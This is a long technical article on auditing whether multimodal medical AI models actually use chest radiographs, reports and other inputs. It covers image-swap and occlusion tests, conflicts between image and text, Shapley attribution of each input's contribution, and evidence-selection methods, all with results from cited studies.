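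Ordinary accuracy gives a different result. MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly without seeing a radiograph, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 452 questions with boxes it scored 91.8%, ahead of even Gemma. It answered Yes to 92.6% of all the questions about findings, which works well on the questions with boxes because every finding in them is present. On the 1,400 questions with a more even mix of Yes and No answers, it scored 46.4%, while always answering No would have scored 53.6%.

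The same habit could raise scores on the standard medical benchmarks. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that their closed-ended questions mostly ask about abnormalities that are present.

To make a fairer comparison, Lotfinia and colleagues selected the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the radiograph and calculated balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Giving the same answer to every question scores 50%. Gemma scored 63.4%, Qwen 61.0%, MedGemma-1.5-4B 57.4% and the better text-only control 53.0%. RAD-DINO scored 66.0%, but it could answer only the 1,400 questions about findings. On questions that both the model and the text-only control answered, Gemma led the control by 10.4 points, Qwen by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. These leads are statistically significant but small, given that the control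 had no radiograph.

On the report sentences, Gemma and Qwen beat the control by about 29 points in ordinary accuracy but by less than 1 point in balanced accuracy. Most of these sentences contain errors, so a model that readily answers No gets a high ordinary accuracy. The swap premium excludes the report sentences, which may explain why MedGemma-1.5-4B had a higher swap premium than Qwen but a lower balanced accuracy. On CheXpert, which has no such sentences, MedGemma-1.5-4B beat Qwen on both measures.

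### Covering the marked region

For the occlusion test, the researchers covered the box on each of the 452 radiographs that had boxes with a black rectangle and asked the question again. They then uncovered the box and put a rectangle of the same size elsewhere. In one version it went in the corner of the image farthest from the box, and in the other it went in an anatomically matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

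The occlusion rates follow the same pattern as the swap rates:

- The causal grounding rate is the share of correct answers that change when the rectangle covers the box.
- Irrelevant-mask stability is the share that stay the same when the rectangle is elsewhere.
- The grounding premium is the grounding rate − (100 − stability).

For MedGemma-1.5-4B, covering the box changed 33.5% of correct answers, while placing a rectangle in the corner changed 5.6%. The premium is the difference, 27.9 percentage points. With the rectangle in the matched position, 15.3% of correct answers changed, which reduced the premium to 18.2 points.

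| System | Changed with box covered | Premium, corner | Premium, matched position |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

Covering a corner often hides little of medical interest, so it is an easy comparison. Covering the mirrored position is a stricter one, but it can hide real evidence when a disease affects both lungs. The effect of covering the finding probably lies between the estimates from these two comparisons. LLaVA-Med changed no answers, and Mistral answered Yes to only 25 of the 452 questions, too few to interpret.

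RAD-DINO had the highest swap premium of all the systems but the lowest grounding rate among the image users. It works only from the image, so a low grounding rate doesn't show that a system ignores the image. Its classifiers may rely on features spread across the radiograph, which a single rectangle would leave mostly visible. An auditor who ran only the occlusion test could easily misjudge it.

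Some findings also have more than one box, but the rectangle covered only one at a time. On the 276 radiographs with a single box, Gemma's grounding rate rose to 37.6% while Qwen's fell to 13.3%, so the extra boxes can't explain all the low rates.

Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen were less confident, on average, when their correct answers depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the rectangle covered the box and 99.7% for those that did not. For Qwen, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and some gap is expected because a small disturbance can change an answer more easily if the model was already unsure. Even so, high confidence is not a sign that an answer depended on the marked region. LLaVA-Med, which said Yes to everything, was 98.0% confident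 on average when it was wrong.

### Differences between findings, and the quality of the boxes

An occlusion test depends on the boxes being in the right place. Two of the study's radiologists checked a sample of 120 boxes, 15 for each of eight findings, and rated a box accurate if it covered the main location of the finding. Sebastian Ziegelmayer rated 58 boxes accurate and Tri-Thien Nguyen rated 47 accurate, but only 40 were rated accurate by both.

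The quality of the boxes varied greatly between findings, as did the grounding rates:

| Finding | Gemma-4-26B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Boxes that both radiologists rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.0 | 35.1 | 3.0 | 15 of 15 |
| Pneumonia | 46.2 | 53.1 | 34.5 | 5 of 15 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5 of 15 |
| Fluid around the lung | 5.9 | 8.8 | 25.0 | 4 of 15 |
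| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 9.2 | 37.7 | 32.7 | 3 of 15 |
| Lung opacity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1 of 15 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 50.0 | 69.7 | 29.6 | 0 of 15 |

The eighth finding, air around the lung, had too few correct answers from Gemma and Qwen to compare.

Edema has the highest grounding rates for two of the three models, but the worst boxes. It often affects both lungs, and covering the matched position also changed between a third and more than half of these models' correct answers about it. Its high rates are therefore weak evidence that the models used the right part of the image. The boxes for an enlarged heart are much better, so the gap between Gemma and Qwen on that finding probably reflects a real difference between the models.

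For atelectasis, swapping the image gave results consistent with occluding it. When the new radiograph had the opposite label, three of the four systems in the "uses image" group changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers about atelectasis. For pneumonia and consolidation, the four systems changed between 66.7% and 91.6% of their correct answers. A system in this group may therefore hardly use the image for one finding, so an auditor should report each finding separately.

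The effect also varied with the type of radiograph. Covering the box changed 72.1% of Gemma's correct answers on radiographs taken from behind the patient but only 21.0% on those taken from the front, which often come from portable machines at the bedsides of sicker patients. The two types also contain different mixes of findings, and Lotfinia and colleagues did not adjust for that.

### How radiologists did on the same tests

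Nguyen and a third radiologist, Lisa Adams, answered the same questions about 200 radiographs, half of which showed the finding. All three radiologists are authors of the study, but they could not see the labels or the models' answers while reading. Nguyen got 86.0% right and Adams 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

The image users' main weakness was false alarms. They answered Yes for between 40% and 49% of the radiographs without the finding, compared with 14% for Nguyen and 26% for Adams. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 is 72 for Nguyen and 64 for Adams, far above the systems' swap premiums of 22.7 to 41.8. The comparison is rough because the radiologists read original images rather than swapped ones and answered different questions. But it suggests that faulty labels and hard cases don't fully explain the systems' low premiums.

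The three radiologists also read a second set of 80 radiographs, all with the finding present. They scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without the images, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. The set over-represents cases that other models had got wrong. A larger problem is that always answering Yes would score 100%, so a comparison with doctors also needs cases where the finding is absent.

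Covering the boxed region changed 38.4% of Nguyen's correct answers and 13.3% of Adams's. The three multimodal models that used the image fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. On the 50 radiographs whose boxes Nguyen rated accurate, the rates rose to 62.2% for Nguyen and 24.4% for Adams, and the models ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. On the second set, covering the boxed region changed 33.9% of Nguyen's correct answers and none of Adams's.

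The instructions probably explain part of this difference. Lotfinia and colleagues told the radiologists to give their best judgement from the rest of the image if a rectangle hid the relevant region, and Adams may have been more willing to do so. The radiologists could also have noticed that rectangles appeared only on radiographs with the finding. Whatever the reason, the two specialists' rates differed by a factor of almost three, so there is no single human rate that a model should match.

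### Look-alike images

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* replaces each image with the most similar one in the collection that has a different correct answer. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. It then subtracts the tested model's accuracy with the replacement images from its accuracy with the real ones, scoring both against the original answers. A model that uses the images should lose a lot of accuracy, because the original answer is supposed to be wrong for the replacement.

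The study tested four models on ten benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. The look-alikes lowered the models' scores by at most 6.5 points on the medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on the general ones, which included everyday photographs and charts.

This may mean that the models make less use of medical images, but there are other explanations. Two chest radiographs can look almost identical apart from a faint shadow, so a model might process both and still not detect the difference. The models also had less accuracy to lose. In a smaller test on four medical benchmarks, the base model scored 56.5% with the real images and 43.8% when the researchers cut them up and shuffled the pieces. The retrieval also requires only that the look-alike's stored answer be different, and that answer may be to a different question. If so, the original answer could still be right for the look-alike.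 Matching on the label of a particular finding, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

The study also used look-alikes to train a model called CORAL. During training, CORAL earned 1 point for a correct answer and another 0.5 if its answer to the look-alike was different. It answered 63.3% of 400 test questions correctly, compared with 56.5% for the model it started from. The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%.

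However, CORAL gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images on 69.8% of questions, up from 51.8% before training, so by that measure it had become less sensitive to the image. The training rewarded any change of answer, even one that didn't suit the look-alike, so a model could earn the extra points by answering erratically. The paper also acknowledges that some of its training and test benchmarks overlap.

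### What else changes with the finding

A positive swap premium shows that the answers depend on something in the image that tends to accompany the label. That could be the finding itself or a medical device. For example, patients with air around a lung often have a drain in the chest. A model that had learned to detect drains instead of the air would answer Yes more often for radiographs with the finding than for those without it, which would produce a positive premium.

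The angle and quality of the radiograph could give similar clues. To check the angle, Lotfinia and colleagues looked only at the 680 questions where both replacements were taken from the same side of the patient as the original. The four image users had premiums of 16.1 to 33.5 on these questions, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall, and all stayed in the "uses image" group. Clues from the angle may explain some of the drop, though the mix of questions also changed. This check doesn't control for devices or other diseases. Ruling those out would take pairs of radiographs that differ only in the finding.

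Occlusion can help detect a model's reliance on devices, because covering the finding may leave the drain visible. If the answer stays the same, the auditor has a reason to suspect that the model relied on the drain. But there may also be legitimate evidence outside the box. An enlarged heart often comes with fluid in the lungs, and a radiologist with the heart covered might reasonably use the fluid as a clue. The size of the covered box can also reveal the answer, since a box drawn around an enlarged heart is large. Either effect might help explain why RAD-DINO kept 99% of its correct answers about enlarged hearts with the box covered, even though these boxes were the most accurate. The auditor can't tell from an unchanged answer which of these explanations is right.

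Results can also depend on image resolution and prompt wording. When the researchers raised the resolution from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels, MedGemma-1.5-4B's grounding rate fell by 13.3 points on 75 radiographs that it answered correctly at both resolutions. When they dropped the instruction to answer in a single word, LLaVA-Med mostly returned nothing. Their software recorded its few replies as No because they contained phrases such as "The chest No. is a reference number". The researchers did not repeat the swaps with other wordings, so the three groups apply only to the original wording.

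### Swapping the image when a report is present

A model in a hospital may receive a written report along with the radiograph. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested whether a report affects how often a model's answers change when the radiograph is replaced. They showed 3,199 radiographs to MedGemma-27B and asked 14 questions about each. They then replaced the radiograph, nearly always with one from a different examination of the same patient, and kept the question and any report the same. This changed 20.94% of the answers when there was no report but only 4.26% when there was one.

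With the report present, answers rarely changed, and they were no more likely to change when the finding differed. Under a slightly different prompt, answers changed in 4.30% of cases where the new radiograph had a different label for the finding and 4.81% where it had the same label. The difference, calculated like the swap premium, is about −0.5 percentage points, although these rates include answers that were wrong to begin with. In a version with one question per radiograph, a warning that the report might be wrong barely affected how often answers changed (1.50% with the warning and 1.22% without it).

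An auditor who can see a model's probabilities can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also measured how far each swap moved the logarithm of the odds of a yes. With the report present, the swap moved it by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of cases, but only 4.7% of the answers changed. A shift of 0.5 turns a 90% probability of yes into about 94% or 85%.

Results also varied by finding, which the average doesn't show. Without the report, the model answered yes almost every time to questions about five of the findings, so a new image was unlikely to change those answers. For atelectasis and medical devices, answers changed less often without the report than with it.

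Relying on the report isn't a mistake if the report correctly describes the radiograph. But if the report is out of date, like the old letter in the invented case, the model may repeat an old finding no matter how clear the new radiograph is.

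## Measuring how much each type of input counts

Swapping the image can show that the radiograph has little influence on a model's answers when a report is present, but the auditor also needs to change the text to measure the report's influence.

### Setting the image against the text

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, each with accompanying text, and asked whether the radiograph was normal. Half were normal, and each of the others showed exactly one of five findings. The researchers then created two kinds of conflict:

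- A text shift keeps the radiograph but replaces the text with that of a patient who has the opposite label.
- An image shift keeps the text but replaces the radiograph with one that has the opposite label.

In both cases, an answer counts as correct if it matches the original patient's label. High accuracy after a text shift therefore means the model followed the image, while high accuracy after an image shift means it followed the text.

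| Accuracy (%) | Both inputs | Text only | Text shift | Image shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 17 | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78 | 78 | 20 | 78 |
| MedGemma | 76 | 81 | 28 | 72 |

The first four models scored almost as they would have if they had ignored the image. A model that answers from the text alone and is right 83% of the time will be right about 17% of the time when the text comes from a patient with the opposite label. MedGemma used the image slightly more, but it was less accurate with both inputs than with the text alone.

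Restrepo and colleagues also report a negative flip rate, which they define as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. It ranged from 31.3% for Janus-Pro to 66.0% for Gemini 3 Pro after a text shift, and from 2.0% to 15.5% after an image shift. The rates for text shifts look too low for that definition. Gemini's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers, or about 80%, became wrong. Its published rate would fit if the researchers had divided by all cases instead, but GPT-5's 61.9% would still be slightly too low.

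The two proprietary models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, followed misleading text at least as readily as the open models did. An instruction to put the image first made no meaningful difference. The proprietary models did better in a second experiment, where the researchers added up to five invented reports of earlier examinations, such as a brain scan or a knee X-ray. The reports described normal results when the current radiograph was abnormal, and vice versa. With all five reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini's from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. MedGemma, another open model, lost only 4 points. Restrepo and colleagues call these reports irrelevant, but one of the five described an earlier chest X-ray, which a doctor might reasonably consider.

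The wording of the question also affected the answers. The researchers tried four wordings and measured agreement between the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the conflict experiment, kappa was 0.80 for Qwen2-VL, about 0.75 for the two proprietary models and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. Because Janus-Pro's agreement was close to chance, its low flip rate is little evidence that it is reliable.

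### When following the text is reasonable

A model that relies mostly on the text isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the text may be the better evidence. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone but only 67% from the image alone. If its errors on the two were independent, the text-only answer would be right and the image-only answer wrong in 27% of cases (0.83 × 0.33), and the reverse in 11% (0.17 × 0.67), so the text-only answer would be right in about 71% of disagreements. Following the text is probably GPT-5's best policy for ordinary patients, given how poorly it reads these radiographs.

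The labels in MIMIC-CXR also favour the text, because they come from software that reads the radiologists' reports. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text they supplied as a report in some places and as a clinical history in others. A report on the same radiograph comes close to stating the label, so a model should give it substantial weight. A model has less reason to follow a history written before the examination when the radiograph contradicts it. No radiologists took the test, so it is unclear how often a person would accept a misleading report.

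An auditor who finds that a model relies mostly on text should check how often text in the hospital's records is outdated or belongs to another patient, and whether the model could have got the answer from the image.

### Dividing a prediction with the Shapley value

A conflict test gives the model contradictory inputs, which may be rare in practice. For a prediction from ordinary inputs, the auditor can measure each input's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The auditor runs the model with every combination of inputs and averages how much adding each input changes the prediction.

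Suppose a model puts the probability of fluid around the lung at 0.10 with no input, 0.30 with the image, 0.70 with the text and 0.80 with both. The image adds 0.20 by itself but only 0.10 once the text is present. Writing v for the model's output, its Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ(image) = ½[(v(image) − v(none)) + (v(both) − v(text))] = ½[(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.70)] = 0.15.

For the text, the calculation is

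φ(text) = ½[(v(text) − v(none)) + (v(both) − v(image))] = ½[(0.70 − 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = 0.55.

The two values add up to 0.70, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The text's share is 0.55/0.70, or 79%.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) turned this idea into *MM-SHAP*, a score for vision-language models. It measures an input's importance from the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They objected to measuring importance by how much accuracy falls without the input, because a model that misreads an image may be wrong both with and without it. Accuracy then doesn't fall, even though the model relied on the image.

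The method divides the input into small pieces, usually words or parts of words for the text and 16 patches for the image. The Shapley value of a piece is its average effect over every order in which the auditor could add the pieces. With p pieces there are 2^p combinations, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 2p + 1. They then drop the signs, add up the values for each type of input and calculate the text's share:

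text share = Σ|φ(text pieces)| / (Σ|φ(text pieces)| + Σ|φ(image patches)|).

They tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. On a benchmark where models judge whether a caption matches an image, the average text share was 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the ALBEF versions. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), the same researchers extended the method to four models that generate text answers.

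A share doesn't show whether the model used its inputs well. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6% between two sets of counting questions, while its text share only fell from 47.3% to 46.4%. One ALBEF version accepted practically every caption, including all the mismatched ones, yet its text share on matching pairs was 64.1%. Shares always add up to 100%, even when neither input has much effect on the output, so the auditor should also report the sizes of the contributions.

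Dropping the signs also makes MM-SHAP count effects that cancel out. If one sentence in a report raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the text has no net effect, but MM-SHAP counts a contribution of 0.6. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, criticize this loss of direction and point out that the results also depend on how the auditor hides parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank blacken image patches and replace words with a mask symbol, and a model may respond to the replacements themselves.

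### Interactions between the inputs

Even an exact Shapley value can hide how the inputs work together. The three invented models below give the same output with both inputs, and each has Shapley values of 0.35 for the image and 0.35 for the text:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Image only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Text only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
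| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fall when the image is missing | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.70 | −0.70 |

Model A adds up two separate pieces of evidence, Model B needs both at once, and Model C can manage with either. If the radiograph failed to upload, Model C's output would stay the same, while Model B's would drop to its starting point. A share of 50% for each input describes all three equally well. The last row shows the difference between them, which is

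interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none).

In the earlier example, the interaction is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.70 + 0.10 = −0.10, so the image and text partly duplicate each other.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale of the output. Nnamdi and colleagues' late-fusion predictor adds a logit from the vital signs to one from the notes, so the two don't interact on the logit scale. But if those logits are 0.4 and 1.1, and a missing stream counts as 0, the predicted probability is 0.50 with neither stream, 0.60 with the vital signs alone, 0.75 with the notes alone and 0.82 with both, which gives an interaction of about −0.03. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a similar problem by using the logarithm of the predicted risk. It concludes that its models of brain tumour survival mostly add up the evidence from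 tissue slides and gene activity.

InterSHAP measures what percentage of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between types of input. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the figure was 1.34% for a model of hospital data from MIMIC. It rose to 2.54% after training was changed to encourage interactions, though the reported ranges overlap.

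Such low percentages don't prove that interactions are rare. In the version *MSCR* (2026) defines, the auditor averages each interaction over all cases before taking its absolute value. If two inputs reinforce each other in half the patients and duplicate each other to the same degree in the rest, the average is zero. An auditor should also look at the interactions for individual patients.

An input can also contribute almost nothing on average but still be useful in combination with others. On one task in *Lluna* (2026) that used video, audio and subtitles, the subtitles had a Shapley value of −0.007 nats (a unit of information). Their interactions with the audio and the video were both about +0.029, so the subtitles probably helped when the other two were present.

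Amit and colleagues propose separating information into the part that only one input provides, the part that both provide, and the part that appears only when the inputs are combined. They illustrate the last part with an output that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither alone helps predict the output, but together they determine it. However, their contribution score uses only the information unique to each input. In this example that is zero for both, so the score is zero divided by zero.

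### Routes that an auditor can switch off

Developers can also make a model easier to audit by keeping the routes from its inputs to its output separate. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive-care predictor with ten such routes. Its three inputs are clinical notes, chest radiographs, and structured measurements such as vital signs. Three routes carry one input each, six carry pairs, and one combines all three. Each pair has two routes because using the notes to adjust the radiograph's features, for example, is a different calculation from using the radiograph to adjust the notes' features.

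For each patient and each possible diagnosis, the model combines the routes as

d = Σ R_r α_r e_r,

where e_r is the list of numbers that route r produces, α_r is how active the route is for that patient, and R_r is how relevant the model rates it for that diagnosis. The R_r values add up to 1. To test the model without radiographs, the auditor turns off the six routes that involve them and rescales the other four R_r values to add up to 1. The model needs no retraining, and the same is true when Nnamdi and colleagues remove one type of input from *Tree-of-Evidence*.

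Hooman and colleagues used 6,677 intensive-care stays to predict death and 11,230 to predict 25 diagnoses. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it (0.50 for random guessing).

| Inputs left on | AUROC for death | Average AUROC for diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Notes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
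| Radiographs | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Measurements and notes | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Measurements and radiographs | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The full model beat the best of the four comparison models by 0.03 on both tasks, so keeping the routes separate didn't reduce accuracy here.

The results for predicting death show how much an input's contribution can depend on the others. Adding radiographs to the measurements lowered the AUROC by 0.06, but adding them to the measurements and notes raised it by 0.06. Any single figure for the radiographs would average over these opposite effects. This may be partly because the model had trained only on patients with all three inputs, so its scores with some inputs turned off may reflect how badly it handles an unfamiliar combination. Retraining it without the radiographs would help settle this.

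Masking also revealed a case where the route weights were misleading. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, the model placed 40% of its weight on the route that uses the notes to adjust the radiograph's features. Hooman and colleagues measured performance on each diagnosis with F1, which combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. F1 fell only from 0.61 with all inputs to 0.60 without radiographs, but it fell to 0.12 without notes.

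A route that combines two inputs can carry information from just one of them, so its weight doesn't show which input mattered. The weight also multiplies a list of numbers that may be large or small, so a route with 40% of the weight may not account for 40% of the decision.

Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model used a shortcut, such as particular keywords in the notes. But a chest radiograph doesn't show a stroke, so the model should find the evidence in the notes. The researchers left out discharge summaries because these contain the diagnoses, but other notes from the same stay could name them too. An auditor would have to read the notes to see whether they describe the patient's symptoms or simply state the diagnosis.

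For respiratory failure, the dependence ran the other way. F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.51 without radiographs but only to 0.62 without notes.

### Whether another measurement supports the signal

A model could depend on a tissue slide for a bad reason, such as the way a particular hospital stains its samples. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, developed a procedure called DECAT to look for such problems. All of its developers work for the drug company AstraZeneca. Given a prediction task and one type of input, DECAT returns one of four verdicts, or "indeterminate" if the evidence is too weak:

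- Shared signal: the input predicts the outcome reliably, and another type of measurement supports it.
- Modality-specific signal: the input predicts the outcome reliably, but the signal doesn't appear in the other measurement.
- Spurious signal: the input predicts the outcome, but the predictions are unstable when the mix of patients changes.
- No signal: the input doesn't predict the outcome.

To use DECAT, an auditor needs the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers into which it converts each input), not just its answers. DECAT first checks whether a patient's slide embedding matches that patient's gene-activity embedding better than it matches those of other patients. It then tests whether an embedding predicts the outcome better than it predicts shuffled labels. If the model separates information shared between input types from information specific to one type, DECAT checks which part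 the prediction depends on. Finally, it checks whether the prediction is stable across groups of patients. If it isn't, DECAT classes the prediction as spurious, regardless of the earlier results.

Steiner and colleagues tested DECAT on 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. One task was to predict from a slide whether a tumour had many mutations. The AUROC was 0.24 lower when they compared patients only with others who had the same type of cancer, so the model had partly been recognizing the cancer type. DECAT detected the problem without being given the cancer types, although the researchers had made this easier by filling one group with patients who had extreme values.

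DECAT's verdicts depend heavily on the model's design. Models such as CLIP mix shared and modality-specific information in one embedding, so DECAT can't tell the two apart. On the cancer data, it wrongly reported a shared signal in 83% to 84% of the cases where there was none. More data can increase the error rate. In a simulation with another model of this kind, it rose from near zero with 50 patients to 22% with 1,000. DECAT can make far fewer errors on models that separate the information. Its error rate on the cancer data was 12% when the separation was strong, but it returned "indeterminate" for 51% to 69% of these models' cases.

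The stability check also works only if the patient groups differ in the feature that misleads the model. When the groups didn't differ in that feature, DECAT identified just 4% to 5% of spurious signals in the simulation. An auditor who compares two hospitals that use the same staining method could easily miss a model's reliance on the stain.

Steiner and colleagues require the inputs to be independent measurements of the patient, which rules out clinical notes. A radiology report, for example, is someone's reading of the radiograph, so agreement between the two adds no independent evidence. For a model that takes a radiograph and its report, an auditor could still use DECAT's tests for signal and stability on the radiograph, but couldn't rely on a DECAT result that the two inputs share a signal.

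## Searching for the smallest set of evidence that reproduces a decision

A doctor who knows only that a prediction depended mostly on the vital signs still doesn't know which hours to check. Tree-of-Evidence, the method that Nnamdi and colleagues built around their intensive-care predictor, searches for a few evidence units that produce nearly the same risk estimate as the whole record. A doctor could then review five items instead of a full day of measurements and every radiology report.

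### Three measures of the selected evidence

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 0.86. The auditor selects three evidence units, runs the model on those alone and gets 0.83. Running it on everything except those three gives 0.55. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, defined two measures that use such runs:

- Sufficiency is the confidence in the original prediction with the full input minus the confidence with only the selected evidence. Here it is 0.86 − 0.83 = 0.03, and lower is better.
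- Comprehensiveness is the confidence with the full input minus the confidence without the selected evidence. Here it is 0.86 − 0.55 = 0.31, and higher is better.

Nnamdi and colleagues calculate comprehensiveness in the same way, but they report sufficiency as the model's AUROC on the selected evidence alone, so for them higher is better. They also report the fidelity error, which is the average absolute difference between the model's predicted probabilities from the full input and from the selected evidence. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If using only the selected evidence halved every patient's predicted risk, the AUROC would stay the same, but the fidelity error would be large.

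Evidence can be sufficient without being comprehensive. If a patient's blood pressure is low all day, the readings from any one hour might be enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them would change little because the other hours show the same thing. The auditor could then say that those readings are enough to support the decision, but not that the decision depended on them.

### Training the predictors and the selector

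Nnamdi and colleagues first train one predictor on the hourly measurements and another on the report passages, keeping every unit present throughout training. The first predictor reads the hours in sequence. The second uses BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, to convert each passage into a list of numbers, then averages the lists. Both predictors also receive the radiograph findings and electrocardiogram measurements.

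The researchers then freeze the predictors' weights and train a small network called a selector for each type of evidence. The selector scores every unit, and only the highest-scoring units reach the frozen predictor. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions more accurate. Because each unit is either included or excluded, the selection step provides no gradient to learn from, so training uses a smooth approximation to calculate how to change the scores. The selectors account for about 98,000 of the system's 109 million parameters.

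A selector scores each unit separately, so its favourites may all repeat the same information. The search therefore tests combinations.

### The search, step by step

The method, called beam search, starts with an empty set and tries adding each of 44 candidate units, which are the 24 hours and the 20 report passages with the highest selector scores. It keeps the eight best sets, tries adding one more unit to each, keeps the best eight again, and so on. There are 1,086,008 possible sets of five units, but the search reaches five units after testing fewer than 1,400 sets.

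When the search leaves out an hour, it replaces that hour's values with zeros. When it leaves out a passage, it drops the passage from the average. It ranks the sets by

score = C + λ(1 − |p_full − p|) − μK,

where C is the confidence in the original class, p_full is the probability with all the evidence, p is the probability with the selected evidence, and K is the number of units. Nnamdi and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.05.

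Suppose p_full is 0.86 and two units give a probability of 0.84. The model predicted death, so C is also 0.84, and the score is 0.84 + (1 − 0.02) − 0.10 = 1.72. Adding a third unit raises the probability to 0.85 but lowers the score to 0.85 + (1 − 0.01) − 0.15 = 1.69. An extra unit improves the score only if it raises the probability by more than 0.025.

However, the lower score wouldn't stop the search. At each step the published algorithm compares only sets of the same size, so the size penalty lowers all their scores equally and can't affect which ones survive. The size of the final set therefore depends on the stopping rule, which ends the search when the best set reaches a confidence of 0.9 or when the search has added ten units. In this example the search would continue past two units, because 0.84 is below 0.9.

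The middle term is supposed to prevent the search from choosing evidence that exaggerates the risk. With λ = 1 it can't, because any gain in confidence above p_full cancels the penalty for moving away from it. If p_full is 0.86, a set that gives 0.99 and a set of the same size that gives 0.86 have the same score. Setting λ above 1 would fix this.

### Results on hospital records and computer faults

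Nnamdi and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They used 74,829 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, which contains records from a Boston hospital. eICU covers 208 hospitals across the United States. LEMMA-RCA covers faults in computer systems, with measurements from each service in place of vital signs and log messages in place of radiology reports.

| Dataset and prediction | AUROC, all evidence | AUROC, five units | Fidelity error |
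|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, death in hospital | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| MIMIC-IV, stay longer than 7 days | 0.747 | 0.740 | 0.031 |
| MIMIC-IV, death in intensive care | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.042 |
| MIMIC-IV, death after the first 24 hours | 0.794 | 0.784 | 0.041 |
| eICU, death in intensive care | 0.822 | 0.808 | 0.124 |
| LEMMA-RCA, fault | 0.741 | 0.730 | 0.106 |

The MIMIC-IV figures are averages over five training runs, while those for eICU and LEMMA-RCA come from one run each.

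Five units of evidence kept at least 98% of the AUROC on every dataset, but the predicted probabilities were much less stable outside MIMIC-IV. On eICU, the risk predicted from five units differed from the full-record risk by 12 percentage points on average. A doctor who saw only the selected evidence could get quite a different idea of how high a risk the model had predicted for the patient.

The high AUROC also doesn't show, as Nnamdi and colleagues suggest it does, that five units are enough to diagnose a patient. The search uses the full-record prediction to pick evidence that reproduces it, so the AUROC should stay close to the original. Finding those five units required running the model on the whole record first.

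Comprehensiveness was low. For predictions of in-hospital death, removing the five selected units lowered the model's confidence by only 0.11 on average, and removing 24 units lowered it by 0.16. The rest of the record could often support nearly the same prediction, so the selected units are usually one of several adequate sets.

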